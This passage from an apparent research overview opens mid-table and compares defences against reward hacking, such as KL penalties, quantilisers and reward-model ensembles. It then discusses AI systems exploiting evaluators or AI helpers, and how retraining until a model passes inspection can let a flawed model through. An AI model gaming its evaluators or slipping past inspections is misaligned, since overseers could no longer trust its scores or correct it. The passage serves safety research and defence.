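| Early stopping | 85% of the best gain at half the best distance, by Gao and colleagues' formula | Someone can measure the true objective now and then | Gains from further training |
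| KL penalty | Rare answers stay rare unless their scores are very high | Errors are light-tailed and small on common answers | Unusual good answers |
| Quantiliser | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | The trusted distribution is very safe | Strong optimisation, especially of long plans |
| Conservative estimates | Loss at most twice the error limit for the best option | The error limits are valid everywhere | Good but unfamiliar options |
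| Ensemble of reward models | Slight gain in Liu and colleagues' test | The models make different errors | Computing power |
| χ² penalty on visits | Better than the original policy in all five environments | The proxy's correlation is known, and the policy avoids unseen situations | Up to 89% of the possible gain |
| Adversarial training of the evaluator | Fewer errors of the kinds found | Corrections carry over to new attacks | Labour, and perhaps ordinary accuracy |
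| Fresh human labels | Predicted gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds | People recognise the errors | Human labour |

Most of these methods still train the system to raise an evaluator's score. Some researchers expect evaluators to remain exploitable, so they prefer to look for safety schemes that would work even if evaluators can be exploited. They compare schemes by how well the main system can exploit its AI helpers and how much it gains from doing so.

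They consider the risk highest when a system is trained against a learned reward model, and when AIs help people judge a stronger system. They consider imitation less risky because the system learns to match examples and has no score to inflate, but a system trained this way can't do much better than the people it copies.

A more ambitious scheme trains a model to imitate the combined work of many copies of itself, each of which answers part of a question. The researchers consider its risk moderate. The copies have little reason to mislead one another, but a mistake in one answer can spread to the rest. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and nobody has measured how often each scheme fails.

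Inspecting a finished system is one of the safer uses of a fragile tool, but developers can unintentionally reintroduce optimisation pressure if they keep retraining the system until it passes. Suppose an inspection misses a dangerous flaw 5 per cent of the time, and developers make small changes to a flawed model and retrain it after each failure. If the flaw persists and each inspection is independent, they have a 64 per cent chance of accepting a flawed model within 20 attempts. Requiring each version to pass a second inspection, with the same error rate but independent errors, would reduce that chance to 5 per cent.
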